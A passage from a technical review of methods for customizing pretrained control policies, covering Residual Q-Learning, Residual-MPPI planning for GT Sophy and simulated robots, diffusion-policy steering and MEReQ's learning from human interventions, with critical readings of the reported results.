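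The combined rewards are less favorable to Residual Q-Learning than the success rates. Residual SAC and simple addition earn about the same combined reward with the stronger reference policy, and simple addition is slightly ahead with the weaker one. Their success rates differ much more than their rewards because the basic reward deducts the car's distance from its target at every step. A car that gets close quickly and then sticks just outside the permitted error loses little reward, but it hasn't parked. Li and colleagues show an example of this with simple addition. A user who wants a parked car should prefer Residual SAC, although the combined reward doesn't reflect its advantage.

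### Why a new requirement improved the old skill

Customizing the imitation policy raised its parking success from 70.9 to 83.6 percent, although the add-on reward covers only boundary violations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the imitation policy starting out poor, which left room to improve, and to the new requirement, which happened to contain information about the old task. GAIL matches the overall pattern of the demonstrations without being given the goal of stopping in one narrow slot, and the imitation policy had trouble stopping accurately. Once the car approaches the slot, a penalty for touching the boundaries keeps it inside, which helps it reach the target sooner.

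The results for simple addition only partly support this. Simple addition used the same boundary penalty and improved the basic reward just as much, but its success rate did not rise. The penalty probably helped bring the car near its target under both methods, but stopping within the permitted error also depended on how each method combined the penalty with the reference policy.

Li and colleagues suggest exploiting the effect deliberately. Even if nobody can write down the whole reward behind human driving, it's safe to assume that drivers want to avoid collisions, so the user can include collision avoidance in the add-on reward. This would also help with a weakness the researchers acknowledge. The reference policy has to give good guidance in the situations the customized policy encounters, and an imitation policy may never have been trained on those.

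### Three robots trained with PPO

Wang and colleagues tested Residual PPO on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to limit the angle of a hind-leg joint. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to jump higher. Ant, a four-legged robot trained to walk forward, earned extra reward for moving sideways.

Each customization run started from a copy of the reference network and lasted five million steps. The first 5 percent of those steps trained a new value network. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of continuing training: on the add-on reward alone, with a KL penalty, and with separate fidelity and entropy weights (Residual PPO). They also trained a policy on the full reward. The table gives the total reward, with the basic reward in parentheses.

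| Policy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unmodified | 5,357 (5,897) | 5,134 (3,689) | 4,875 (4,581) |
| Add-on reward only | −1,314 (−1,150) | 3,715 (2,224) | 4,341 (726) |
| KL penalty | 5,419 (5,776) | 3,864 (2,400) | 4,019 (369) |
| Residual PPO | 5,488 (5,845) | 4,401 (2,952) | 5,568 (1,341) |
| Trained on the full reward | 5,556 (6,011) | 5,143 (3,669) | 6,185 (3,543) |

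Residual PPO succeeded most clearly on HalfCheetah, where it lost less than 1 percent of the basic reward and achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that full-reward training did. Training on the add-on reward alone reduced the joint angle even further, but the robot could no longer run.

In Hopper, every customized policy had a lower total reward than the unmodified one. There was almost no room for improvement, since the reference policy was already within 9 points of the policy trained on the full reward. Residual PPO raised the add-on reward from 1,444 to 1,450 but lost a fifth of the basic reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a large mismatch between the real reference policy and the theory's assumptions. A user who knew only the add-on reward would have seen a small improvement and missed the drop in basic reward. A separate check of the old skill, such as how far the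 robot travels, would have revealed it.

 A separate check of the old skill, such as how far the robot travels, would have revealed it.

In Ant, Residual PPO raised the total reward by 14 percent, but the basic reward fell from 4,581 to 1,341. The basic reward includes one point per step for staying upright, or about 1,000 points per episode. The rest, forward progress minus a penalty for motor effort, fell proportionally more, from about 3,600 to about 350. The robot could still balance and walk, but it now walked mostly sideways. Full-reward training produced a higher total and kept 77 percent of the basic reward, so the combined reward didn't require so large a loss.

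The comparison with the KL penalty is not quite fair. In Ant, the penalty's weight was a hundredth of Residual PPO's fidelity weight. The robot earned almost 4 points per step for moving sideways, so a penalty of 0.0001 per nat was negligible. In HalfCheetah, the two fidelity weights were similar, and so were the results. A KL penalty with a better-chosen weight might have closed some of the gap in the other two tasks.

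All of these scores come from the best checkpoints across five training runs, so a typical run may do worse. When Wang and colleagues trained the original policies, their best Hopper policy scored 3,689, but the average over five runs was 3,105.

Residual SAC had done better on similar Hopper and Ant tasks in 2023. Li and colleagues raised Hopper's total reward from 4,439 to 4,798 and Ant's from 5,587 to 6,913. Both totals were slightly higher than those of their policies trained on the full reward, but Ant still lost 44 percent of its basic reward. The 2023 and 2025 experiments used different reference policies, and the 2023 Hopper policy was much less consistent, which left more room for improvement.

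Li and colleagues also tried a simulated humanoid, where simple addition scored higher, narrowly with a reference policy from reinforcement learning (6,210 to 6,127, with much more variation) and clearly with one from imitation (9,307 to 7,610). They couldn't get GAIL to work on the humanoid, so they trained the imitation policy with behavior cloning, in which a network learns to copy demonstrated actions directly. They attribute the second result to the cloned policy, which isn't a maximum-entropy policy and has less variety. They say this hurts a method that relies on the policy's probabilities to represent the basic task.

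### Did the KL objective fail in Parking, or did the training?

Li and colleagues also tried to solve Parking by subtracting a KL penalty from the add-on reward at every step and training with SAC. The success rate stayed close to zero. They argue that the add-on reward contains almost no information about how to park, and that keeping the new policy's action probabilities close to the reference policy's is not enough to teach the agent to park.

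Their next experiment undermines that argument. They trained SAC with the reward r_R + ω′ log π, which has the same best policy as Residual Q-Learning, and training failed again. Since an objective that is correct by their own derivation also failed under SAC, the failure of the KL version can't show that its objective was wrong.

The two objectives also overlap, because the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus and SAC normally adds its own. If SAC's bonus was kept at the same weight as the KL penalty, the total entropy weight was twice the fidelity weight. The best policy would then start from the square root of the reference probabilities, which turns a 90–10 choice into a 75–25 one. That could hurt precise parking, but it doesn't explain why the version without the extra bonus also failed.

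The training procedures differ more obviously. An untrained residual Q-network gives every action roughly the same value, so the policy network initially learns to imitate the reference policy, and the car soon gathers experience of parking. In the other two versions, the Q-network has to learn the log-probabilities from experience before it can guide the car. Until then, the car drives more or less at random and rarely ends up in a parking slot.

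Li and colleagues also helped the residual policy in Parking by multiplying its fidelity weight by ten for the first 100,000 steps, so that it would learn to copy the reference policy before improving on it. They describe this step only for the residual policies. Starting all three versions from a copy of the reference policy would have shown how much of the difference between them came from their starting points.

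The 2025 results also suggest that the training caused SAC's failure in Parking. Residual PPO uses the same reward that SAC used there, r_R + ω′ log π, and it learned well in HalfCheetah, as did PPO with a KL penalty. This evidence is indirect, because those runs started from a copy of the reference network and neither paper reports PPO on Parking. Better training wouldn't fix simple addition, because the fault is in its objective.

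*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes another way training can go wrong. If a reference policy draws actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the slope of its log-probability is proportional to 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the slope a hundred times steeper, and training can become unstable. A small σ also makes the penalty severe even in situations far from the demonstrations, where the reference policy's most likely action may be a poor one. Residual SAC follows the same slope, so this problem can't by itself explain why it succeeded in Parking when the other versions failed.

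### A test by another group

Most of the work on this method comes from overlapping groups of authors. They wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers and *MEReQ* (2024), which infers the add-on reward from human interventions. They also wrote the 2024 work on planning, in which Wang and colleagues trained residual SAC for four million steps and treated its scores as an upper bound for their planner.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington, Google DeepMind and Mila independently tested residual SAC on three simulated tasks in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They used an add-on reward of −1 whenever a simulated supervisor stopped the agent. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, the customized policies succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for policies trained only to avoid being stopped. The fidelity weight did not need fine adjustment,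 since values across one or two orders of magnitude gave nearly the best result.

Getting residual SAC to work took some effort. The researchers first ran it with an add-on reward of zero, so it should have left the reference policy unchanged. On HalfCheetah, performance collapsed as soon as the policy network began to change, even though the Q-networks had already trained for a million steps.

They suspect the shape of SAC's action distribution. SAC keeps actions within limits by drawing a number from a normal distribution and squashing it into the range from −1 to 1, which can concentrate probability density near the ends. For example, if a steering policy is centered on straight ahead with a standard deviation of 1 before squashing, its density is about 0.40 at straight ahead and 0.77 at 96 percent of full lock in either direction. An agent that looks for the most likely action would turn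 the wheel almost all the way.

Unequal weights could produce this collapse by changing the objective in a way that nobody intended. SAC software commonly adjusts the entropy weight during training, and if it falls below the fidelity weight, the best policy concentrates on the reference policy's most likely actions.

The remedy was to replace the reference policy's distribution with a normal distribution around its central action, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every state. The agent then stayed close to its original performance when the add-on reward was zero. This change makes the fidelity term a penalty on the squared distance from the reference policy's central action.

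That is far from the theory, in which log-probabilities measure how much each departure would hurt performance on the basic task. A good maximum-entropy driver allows more variation on an open straight than beside a wall, but a fixed standard deviation penalizes the same steering error equally in both places. Residual PPO similarly has less information about which mistakes matter, because Wang and colleagues also used one standard deviation for all states. They chose this because their best Hopper policy scored 3,689 with it, but only 2,512 when the standard deviation could vary with the state.

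## Can behavior be changed while the agent runs, without retraining it?

Retraining produces a new network, which may have lost some of the old one's abilities. A planner can instead leave the network unchanged and adjust its actions while the agent runs. The planner takes the actions that the reference policy proposes, predicts where they would lead, and changes them if another plan scores better. If the user switches the planner off, the agent behaves as it did before. But the planner has to run at every step, and it needs a dynamics model to make its predictions.

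The Residual Q-Learning group's planners in this section use the reference policy's log-probability in place of the unknown basic reward, as the group's training methods do.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

Monte Carlo tree search is a planning method for agents that pick from a short list of actions. It builds a tree of possible futures by simulating one path at a time and explores promising branches more often. In the residual version by Li and colleagues, each branch stores an estimate of the residual Q-function Q_R.

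Within the tree, the search picks actions as the customized policy would if the current estimates were correct, with some random exploration that decreases as visits accumulate. From the edge of the tree onward, the simulation follows the reference policy, and the planner sums the add-on reward. The planner then updates the estimates along the path with the same residual equation that the training methods use.

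The estimate at the edge of the tree is biased because the reference policy doesn't account for the new requirement. For example, if the new requirement is to keep to the right lane, the simulated reference policy may stay in the left lane where the customized policy would move over. The bias matters less as the tree grows, because the reference policy then takes over later.

Li and colleagues tried this with a planner in their Highway task. With the reference policy from reinforcement learning, the planner kept an average lane position of 0.96 (1 is the rightmost lane) and succeeded in 98 percent of episodes. With the imitation policy, the figures were 0.99 and 97 percent. Retraining had given almost the same lane positions, with success rates of 97 percent for the reinforcement learning policy and 93 percent for the imitation policy. The planner's 4-point advantage with the imitation policy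 may be luck, since it drove only 100 episodes and a policy that fails 7 percent of the time has about a 7 percent chance of failing three times or fewer in 100.

The planner also used the simulator itself as its dynamics model, so its predictions were as good as they could be. Tree search does not suit continuous controls, because dividing steering and throttle into just 20 levels each would give 400 actions per step and 160,000 two-step plans.

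### Residual-MPPI, step by step

Residual-MPPI, the method that kept GT Sophy on the course, handles continuous actions by sampling. It builds on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which improves a plan by averaging many random variations of it. At each step, the planner of Wang and colleagues does the following:

1. It runs the reference policy forward in the dynamics model for T steps, always taking the most likely action. The result is the initial plan.
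2. It makes K copies of the plan and adds different random noise ε to the actions in each.
3. It simulates each copy and scores it by add-on reward plus weighted log-probability.
4. It averages the noise sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores, and adds the average to the plan.
5. It executes the first action, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state.

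Leaving out a correction for where the samples are centered, the score and weight of copy *k* are

S_k = Σ_t γ^t [ r_R(s_t, a_t) + ω′ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

w_k = exp( S_k / λ ) / Σ_j exp( S_j / λ )

The temperature λ sets how heavily the average weights the best copies. Suppose Sophy plans to steer at 0.20, which would put the car on the grass, and the planner tries two gentler angles. The table uses λ = 0.5 and gives log-probabilities relative to Sophy's own choice.

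| Steering | Add-on reward | Weighted log-probability | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0.18 |

The weighted average is 0.145. Without the log-probability term it would be 0.115, because the planner would favor the gentlest angle. Neither average can be below 0.10, the gentlest angle the planner sampled.

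The exponential weights have a basis in theory. Wang and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment without discounting, a maximum-entropy policy takes a whole sequence of actions with probability proportional to

exp( ( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) ) / α )

where V(s_T) is the soft value of the state in which the sequence ends. MPPI aims at the same distribution if λ equals α and the noise is very wide. In the experiments the noise was narrow, later steps counted for less, and the planner had no estimate of V(s_T).

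Leaving out that final value does less harm here than in a planner that uses the basic reward itself, because the log-probabilities already account for basic rewards that come after the plan ends. If the plan is short, both planners still miss later add-on rewards.

### How much did the log-probability matter?

Wang and colleagues tested the planner on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, with the same kinds of new requirements as in the Residual PPO experiments. They also tested it on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot that had to limit the angle of a joint. The table gives the total reward, averaged over 500 episodes.

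| Policy | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unmodified | 1,001 | −245 | 7,253 | 6,334 |
| Residual-MPPI | 1,936 | −60 | 7,363 | 6,847 |
| Without the log-probability | 1,940 | −59 | 7,367 | 6,104 |
| With the basic reward instead of the log-probability | 1,850 | −149 | 6,121 | 5,161 |
| The same, without starting from the reference policy's plan | −3,595 | −1,687 | 21 | −2,768 |
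| Retrained with residual SAC for 4 million steps | 2,185 | −11 | 7,683 | 6,963 |

Dropping the log-probability made almost no difference in HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper because the planner's settings gave it next to no influence on the plan. Its fidelity weight was 0.0001 or less in those three tasks, compared with 0.01 in Ant. In HalfCheetah the weight was 0.0000001, so reducing the joint angle by a thousandth of a radian for one step counted as much as a gain of 100,000 nats in log-probability.

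In Ant, the log-probability did affect the results. Without it, the robot earned 150 more points for moving sideways but lost about 890 points of basic reward, and its total fell below that of the unmodified policy. Walking forward and sideways compete directly, so nothing keeps the robot moving forward when the planner counts only sideways progress.

Wang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over planners with the basic reward to the long-range information in the log-probability. That can't be the main reason in HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper, because the planner with neither the log-probability nor the basic reward did equally well. More likely, the basic reward made a short-range planner worse. In Hopper, the planner with the basic reward looked eight steps ahead, so it could gain a little speed now and lose its balance just after the plan ended. Its scores varied far more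 between episodes than those of the other planners that started from the reference policy, which is consistent with occasional falls.

The old skill was preserved in those three tasks mostly because the planner sampled only actions close to the reference policy's. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.02, for actions that range from −1 to 1. Even among 10,000 samples, the largest change to any one of HalfCheetah's motors would typically be about 0.07, and an average of the samples can't exceed the largest of them. The planner also restarts from the reference policy's choice at every step, so its changes to the actions don't build up from one plan to the next.

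The same restriction limits what the planner can achieve. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with imitation policies, the HalfCheetah policy held the restricted joint at an average angle of 0.33. The planner reduced this only to 0.28, while retraining reduced it to 0.03 and kept the robot running as fast as before. If the desired behavior is far from the reference policy's, small corrections may not reach it.

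The retrained policies have the highest totals in the table, but they are not always the better customizations. In Swimmer, the retrained policy's basic reward fell from 346 to about −2. It had stopped swimming, because a robot that stays still incurs almost no penalty for bending its joint. The policy trained on the full reward also stopped, so stopping was apparently the best solution to the problem as the experimenters defined it. The planner kept 80 percent of the basic reward, so it is the better choice for a user who still wants the robot to swim.

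### Keeping GT Sophy on the course

The racing test was harder because the game keeps running while the planner computes. Ten times a second, the planner simulated up to 500 plans of 15 steps each, or 1.5 seconds of driving, and averaged the best 24. The results cover 30 laps per driver.

| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps per lap | Laps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0, unmodified | 117.8 | 93.1 | – |
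| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 | About 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI with an updated dynamics model | 122.9 | 4.4 | About 2,100 |
| Retrained with residual SAC | 130.0 | 0.9 | Over 80,000 |
| Retrained with residual SAC, stopped early | Did not finish | – | 2,000 |
| Planners without the log-probability | Did not finish | – | About 2,000 |

At ten steps a second, Sophy spent about nine seconds of each lap off the course. The best planner cut that to less than half a second, during which the car only touched the edge. The retrained driver almost never left the course, but it drove in the middle of the road and was seven seconds slower. The planner's driving is clearly preferable in a race, but the slower driver might be preferable on a real track, where one touch of wet grass can end in a crash.

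Here, without the log-probability, the car left the track at the first corner, whether or not the planner had the basic reward. When all the sampled plans stay on the road, the add-on reward is zero for each, so it can't distinguish a plan that sets the car up for the next corner from one that enters the corner too fast. The noise was also larger than in the robot tests (standard deviation 0.035), and small steering errors can quickly put a racing car in a position Sophy would never reach.

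As expected, a larger fidelity weight gave faster laps and more off-course steps. But too small a weight led to slower laps and also more off-course steps, because the planner had too little guidance from Sophy about how to drive.

The 2,000 laps used to train the dynamics model amount to about 65 hours of driving, compared with more than 2,600 hours for retraining the policy. The model predicts the car's motion from the last eight observations and takes the shape of the road from the known map. A further 100 laps, driven by the planner itself, then corrected the model in places where Sophy doesn't usually go. Each of the simulated robots needed 200,000 steps of data. (One sentence in the paper gives 2,000, but the listed settings and the comparison with retraining both use the larger number.)

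The planner also worked after a change of tires. On softer tires, Sophy went faster and left the course more often, spending 131.5 steps per lap off it. The planner reduced this to 8.3 steps, although its model was trained on laps with hard tires. Frequent replanning probably helped, since each new plan starts from the car's actual position rather than its predicted one.

### Robot policies that generate actions from noise

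Many recent robot policies don't provide the log-probability that Residual-MPPI uses. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in several steps until a short sequence of actions, or chunk, remains. Flow-matching policies turn noise into actions in a similar way. Both are easy to sample from, but calculating the probability of a given action takes a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore tried to steer them in other ways, by choosing among finished actions, changing the denoising, or changing the starting noise.

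Choosing among actions requires the least access to the policy. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) proposes value-guided policy steering (V-GPS), in which the policy samples K actions and a separately trained value function Q scores them. The robot then takes the highest-scoring action, or picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/β). As K grows, the random version approaches sampling from a distribution proportional to π(a) exp(Q(a)/β), where π(a) is the policy's probability of action a. V-GPS doesn't need to calculate π(a), because the policy already samples each action in proportion to its probability.

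Using few samples limits how much the agent's behavior can change. With K samples per decision, no action can become more than K times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln K per decision, or 1.6 nats for five samples. This protects the old behavior but makes rare behavior hard to reach. If the policy proposes a useful action 1 percent of the time, five samples include it about 5 percent of the time.

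V-GPS works well when the policy's proposals include the right action but the policy often mistimes it. One policy tended to drop a toy mushroom before reaching the cloth where it belonged. The value function gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until it reached the cloth, and success rose from 35 to 70 percent. In simulation the gains were often smaller. The average success rate of OpenVLA, a large open robot model, rose only from 24 to 27 percent, and some policies got worse at individual tasks. The value function scores how well an action serves the robot's existing instructions, so a user with a new preference would need a value function that includes it.

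Changing the denoising itself can make rare behavior much more common. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, use a dynamics model that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a sequence of actions. The user supplies images of desired outcomes, undesired outcomes or both. A metric *d* is higher when the prediction resembles the desired images and lower when it resembles the undesired ones. At each denoising step *k*, the method shifts the policy's noise estimate ε in the direction that raises *d*:

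ε̂ = ε − s √(1 − ᾱ_k) ∇d

Here ᾱ_k comes from the policy's noise schedule, and *s* is the guidance strength. The aim is to sample roughly from π(a) exp(s·d(a)), so *s* corresponds to 1/β. If *s* is too large, the partly denoised actions become unlike anything the policy saw in training. Its noise estimates then become inaccurate, the errors compound, and the robot's movements can become jerky or incoherent.

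To remedy this, Du and Song repeat each denoising step several times, as in the earlier Inference-Time Policy Steering (ITPS), so that the policy can correct the actions before the next push. ITPS guides the robot toward a position that a person specifies. *Self-Guided Action Diffusion* (2025) describes it as following the user's intent while staying within the range of the training data. ITPS needs no dynamics model, but it needs exact coordinates, so Du and Song could test it only on objects that stay in place, like drawers and switches. In those tests, it made the desired behavior more common, though less so than DynaGuide did.

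Du and Song also compared DynaGuide with using their metric to choose among finished samples. When the robot had to handle small blocks in random positions, choosing worked about as poorly as no steering. When the policy's training data contained only 1 percent of the original demonstrations of turning on a switch, DynaGuide still got the robot to do it 40 percent of the time, more often than choosing did. When the robot is close to an object, all of its samples may show the same behavior, which leaves no alternative to choose.

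Guidance can take a policy beyond what it learned. Du and Song steered a policy trained only to put cups on saucers toward touching a computer mouse, which appeared in separate data used to train their dynamics model. The robot still preferred the cup but touched the mouse twice as often as before. This is useful if the user wants new behavior, but the reference policy constrains the robot less than it does under V-GPS. *VLS* (2026) raises a related concern that guidance from a separately learned critic can reshape the policy toward whatever the critic scores highly.

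The remaining option is to change the starting noise. If the denoising steps add no further randomness, the noise and the state determine the action. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) train a small policy to choose the noise while the large one stays frozen. Their method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), still involves training, because the small policy learns from rewards by trial and error, but it needs no access to the large policy's weights or denoising steps.

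Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the frozen policy can only produce actions like those in its training data. They also note that its actions match the demonstrations only if the noise comes from the normal distribution used in training, so the argument is weaker for unusual noise. Even ordinary noise guarantees only that an action is possible under the reference policy, not that it is likely. The small policy can choose the noise that produces a one-in-a-million action every time, which V-GPS cannot do with a handful of samples. DSRL's objective also doesn't reward the old task, so a user who wants to keep an old skill has to include it in the reward.

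| Method | What it needs | What keeps it close to the reference policy | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | Varied action samples; a value function, here trained on about 175,000 robot demonstrations | It executes only actions that the policy proposed | Average success on six real-robot tasks rose from 24 to 44 percent |
| ITPS | Access to the denoising steps; a target position | The policy's own denoising, repeated at each step | More of the desired behavior than without steering, less than with DynaGuide (Du and Song's test) |
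| DynaGuide | Access to the denoising steps; a dynamics model; images of outcomes | The same | Desired behavior in 70 percent of simulated trials with fixed objects, and in 72.5 and 80 percent of trials in two real cup tasks |
| DSRL | Control of the starting noise; a reward; 40 to 150 practice episodes on a real robot | The frozen policy generates every action | Success at placing a cube rose from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10, and at turning on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20 |

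The percentages come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. V-GPS and DSRL have been compared directly only once, on two simulated tasks with π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model. DSRL raised success on one of them from about 20 to nearly 100 percent, while V-GPS brought no significant improvement. Nakamoto co-wrote both papers, so careless testing by a rival group doesn't explain the V-GPS result. But only DSRL practiced on the task, for about 10,000 steps.

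Later work tries to reduce what these methods require. *PPGuide* (2026) guides the denoising without needing a dynamics model or a reward at every step. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) replaces DSRL's learned noise policy with a single noise vector that the robot uses in every situation. The paper criticizes DSRL for needing several extra networks and a lot of tuning. It also reports that DSRL fails on large robot models unless the same noise is repeated across the whole action chunk, which the models never saw in training.

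### What steering costs at run time

A retrained policy takes no more computation to run than the original. For each of Sophy's decisions, Residual-MPPI needs up to 7,500 predictions from its dynamics model and as many evaluations of Sophy's own network, all within a tenth of a second. To stay within that limit, Wang and colleagues had to use fewer samples whenever they made the plans longer. In the simulated robot tests, which could be paused for planning, they used 20,000 to 80,000 predictions per decision.

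Choosing among a few samples takes less computation than guidance. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a system that draws five action chunks from a version of π0 and runs at 15 steps a second on one high-end graphics card. A vision-language model sketches the desired path once, at the start, and comparing the samples with it takes less than a millisecond. Guidance takes more computation because each chunk already requires several denoising steps, and DynaGuide repeats each of them and calculates a gradient through its dynamics model every time. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) avoids some of this computation by steering policies that produce their actions in a single step.

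Errors in the dynamics model grow over a plan, in the worst case exponentially, so Wang and colleagues trained their racing model to predict several steps in a row. This model led to 9.0 off-course steps per lap, compared with 13.2 for a model trained to predict only the next step. Planning also tends to pick plans whose scores are too high, because it selects plans by score. If 500 plans are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, the top score is typically too high by about three standard deviations of the error.

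Shorter plans contain less error but can reveal a problem too late to avoid it. A car at 200 kilometers per hour covers about 83 meters in 1.5 seconds. If it has to start braking farther than that from a hairpin to stay on the road, a planner that looks 1.5 seconds ahead won't foresee it reaching the grass until it is too late to brake. Sophy's log-probabilities help the planner brake for Sophy's usual line, but they contain no information about a stricter limit. Wang and colleagues suggest learning a residual Q-function from the data the planner collects and using it to value the state at the end of each plan, but this would require some of the training that planning was supposed to avoid.

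Diffusion policies lack action probabilities, but some large robot models generate actions as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text, and assign a probability to each token. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) steers such a policy by inserting tokens derived from the user's input and letting the policy complete the sequence. In principle, the policy's token probabilities could also supply the fidelity term for a planner.

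Methods that choose among sampled actions need a policy whose actions vary. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that V-GPS has nothing to choose from if the policy always gives the same action in the same situation. Taking more samples doesn't help if none of them would work, so *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the samples as a starting point and improves them over several rounds. If a policy gives only one action and no probabilities, a planner can still add small random changes and keep the ones that serve the new requirement. The planner without the log-probability worked this way. It was good enough for three of the simulated robots but sent the racing car off the track at the first corner.

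## What if the user cannot write the preference as a reward?

Residual Q-Learning and its planners need an add-on reward, but people often know what they want and can't write it as a reward. In *MEReQ*, for example, a robot arm pushes a wine bottle across a table. Pushing too high can knock the bottle over, so the person watching wants the robot to push near the bottom. To write this as a reward, the person has to choose something to measure, decide how fast the penalty grows, and set its weight against the robot's other goals. The experimenters penalized the tool's height above the table, with the penalty reaching its maximum at 10 centimeters. They gave this penalty a weight of 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the bottle's distance from its goal. A person with a joystick can instead take over and push lower.

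Unlike taking over, other kinds of feedback require no skill at the controls. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, ask people to pick the better of two short clips, because ranking behavior is often easier than demonstrating it. Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024), in *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, ask for one score per recorded episode, because they consider judging single actions unintuitive and tiring.

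### Why learn only the difference?

Corrections are rare and concentrate on what the agent gets wrong. If a driver takes over only to move the car into the right lane, the recordings contain few or no collisions and little information about speed. A method that infers the driver's whole reward from them has almost no evidence about collisions or speed, so it may produce a car that keeps right but otherwise drives badly. If the method instead learns only the difference from the reference policy, it can rely on that policy to control speed and avoid collisions.

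There may also be fewer reward weights to estimate. In the highway task from *MEReQ*, the driver's whole reward has three weights (for collisions, speed and lane), but only the lane weight differs from the basic reward. The reduction is smaller if the user wants to change most of what the agent does.

### Learning from interventions

The name MEReQ stands for Maximum-Entropy Residual-Q Inverse Reinforcement Learning. The method assumes that the person's reward is the unknown basic reward plus a weighted sum of features, such as lane position or tool height:

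r_expert(s, a) = r(s, a) + θ · f(s, a)

The user or engineer supplies the list of features f, and the method has to find the weights θ. It works in rounds:

1. The agent acts while a person watches, takes over when they dislike what it does, and hands back control when they are satisfied.
2. The method compares the features of the person's behavior with those of the current policy and adjusts θ.
3. Residual Q-Learning updates the policy in a simulator, using θ · f as the add-on reward.
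4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until θ settles. A new round then begins, unless the person controlled the agent for less than a set share of the last one.

The adjustment in step 2 comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose a sequence of actions with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. The weights that make the observed behavior most likely satisfy a simple condition. With f(ξ) for the total of each feature over a stretch ξ of human control, the gradient is

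Σ_k [ f(ξ_k) − E_θ f(ξ) ]

The first term is what the person did, and the second is what the best policy for the current weights would do on average over a stretch of the same length. If the person keeps further right than the policy, the weight on lane position rises until the averages match. The basic reward r affects only the second term, through the best policy's behavior, and Residual Q-Learning can find that policy without knowing r.

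This inference also removes some of the guesswork about how to weight the new reward against the old one. Suppose the reference policy picks the right-hand lane of two 20 percent of the time, and the person picks it 80 percent of the time. With fidelity and entropy weights of 1, the add-on reward that turns 20 percent into 80 is 2.8 (ln 16). With both weights at 0.1, it is 0.28, and the customized policy is the same, so the person's driving determines the balance. If they also picked the right-hand lane 20 percent of the time, the inferred add-on reward would be zero.

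### How well did MEReQ keep the old skill?

The researchers tested MEReQ on four simulated tasks with a simulated expert. A car had to keep to the right lane, and a robot arm had to push a bottle near its base, press harder while erasing a whiteboard, and grasp a pillow by its center. For each task, the expert's reward was the basic reward plus one extra term. The expert took over according to fixed rules. In the highway task, it took over after two consecutive steps in which its probability of choosing the car's action was below about 20 percent, roughly the chance of picking that action at random from the five available.

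The baselines included two methods that infer the expert's whole reward, one starting from the reference policy and one from a random network. Two others, HG-DAgger and IWR, imitate the expert's actions directly. In all four tasks, MEReQ needed fewer time steps of expert control than any of these to bring the intervention rate down to 15, 10 or 5 percent, on average over eight runs per method. One takeover can last many time steps, so this measure is different from the number of takeovers.

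Starting from the old network helped the whole-reward method only briefly. In the bottle task, its intervention rate rose after one round to match that of the version that started from a random network.

In the bottle task, MEReQ's advantage over the baselines was mainly that it kept more of the old skill. All methods except IWR matched the expert's tool height well, so they had mostly learned the new preference. MEReQ came closer than the baselines to the expert on the other three features: the tool's distance from the bottle, the bottle's distance from the goal, and the effort of the movement.

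In three further tests, a person supervised the highway simulation and a real robot arm that pushed a bottle or grasped a pillow. *MEReQ* reports that its method needed fewer rounds and fewer steps of human control than the methods that infer the whole reward. In the highway test, training stopped when the person controlled fewer than 100 of the 2,000 steps in a round. But each task had only one operator and three trials per method, so the results depend heavily on that operator's skill and tolerance.

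The method also benefited from receiving a list of the features that might differ. If the list contained only the right feature, the method would have only one weight to find. A user who can't say what bothers them may not be able to provide such a list.

### Scoring old recordings

Dynamic Policy Fusion reuses recordings from the reference policy's original training, so it needs no new driving or practice. In Palattuparambil and colleagues' experiments, each of 2,000 recorded episodes received a score for how often the agent satisfied the user's preference, such as driving in a favorite lane. A recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step, learned to predict the score from what had happened so far. Its predictions serve as a Q-function Q′ for the preference, and the change in prediction from one step to the next serves as a reward.

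The method turns Q′ into an "intent policy" with probabilities proportional to exp(Q′/T′), and does the same for the task's own Q-function Q with temperature T. It then combines the two:

π̂(a | s) ∝ √( π_task(a | s) π_intent(a | s) )

Because of the square root, combining two identical policies gives the same policy, whereas a plain product would turn a 70–30 choice into an 84–16 one. The square root also limits how far the combined policy π̂ departs from π_task, since KL(π_task ‖ π̂) is at most half of KL(π_task ‖ π_intent). In the experiments, however, the agent always took the most likely action, which the square root doesn't change, so it maximized Q/T + Q′/T′.

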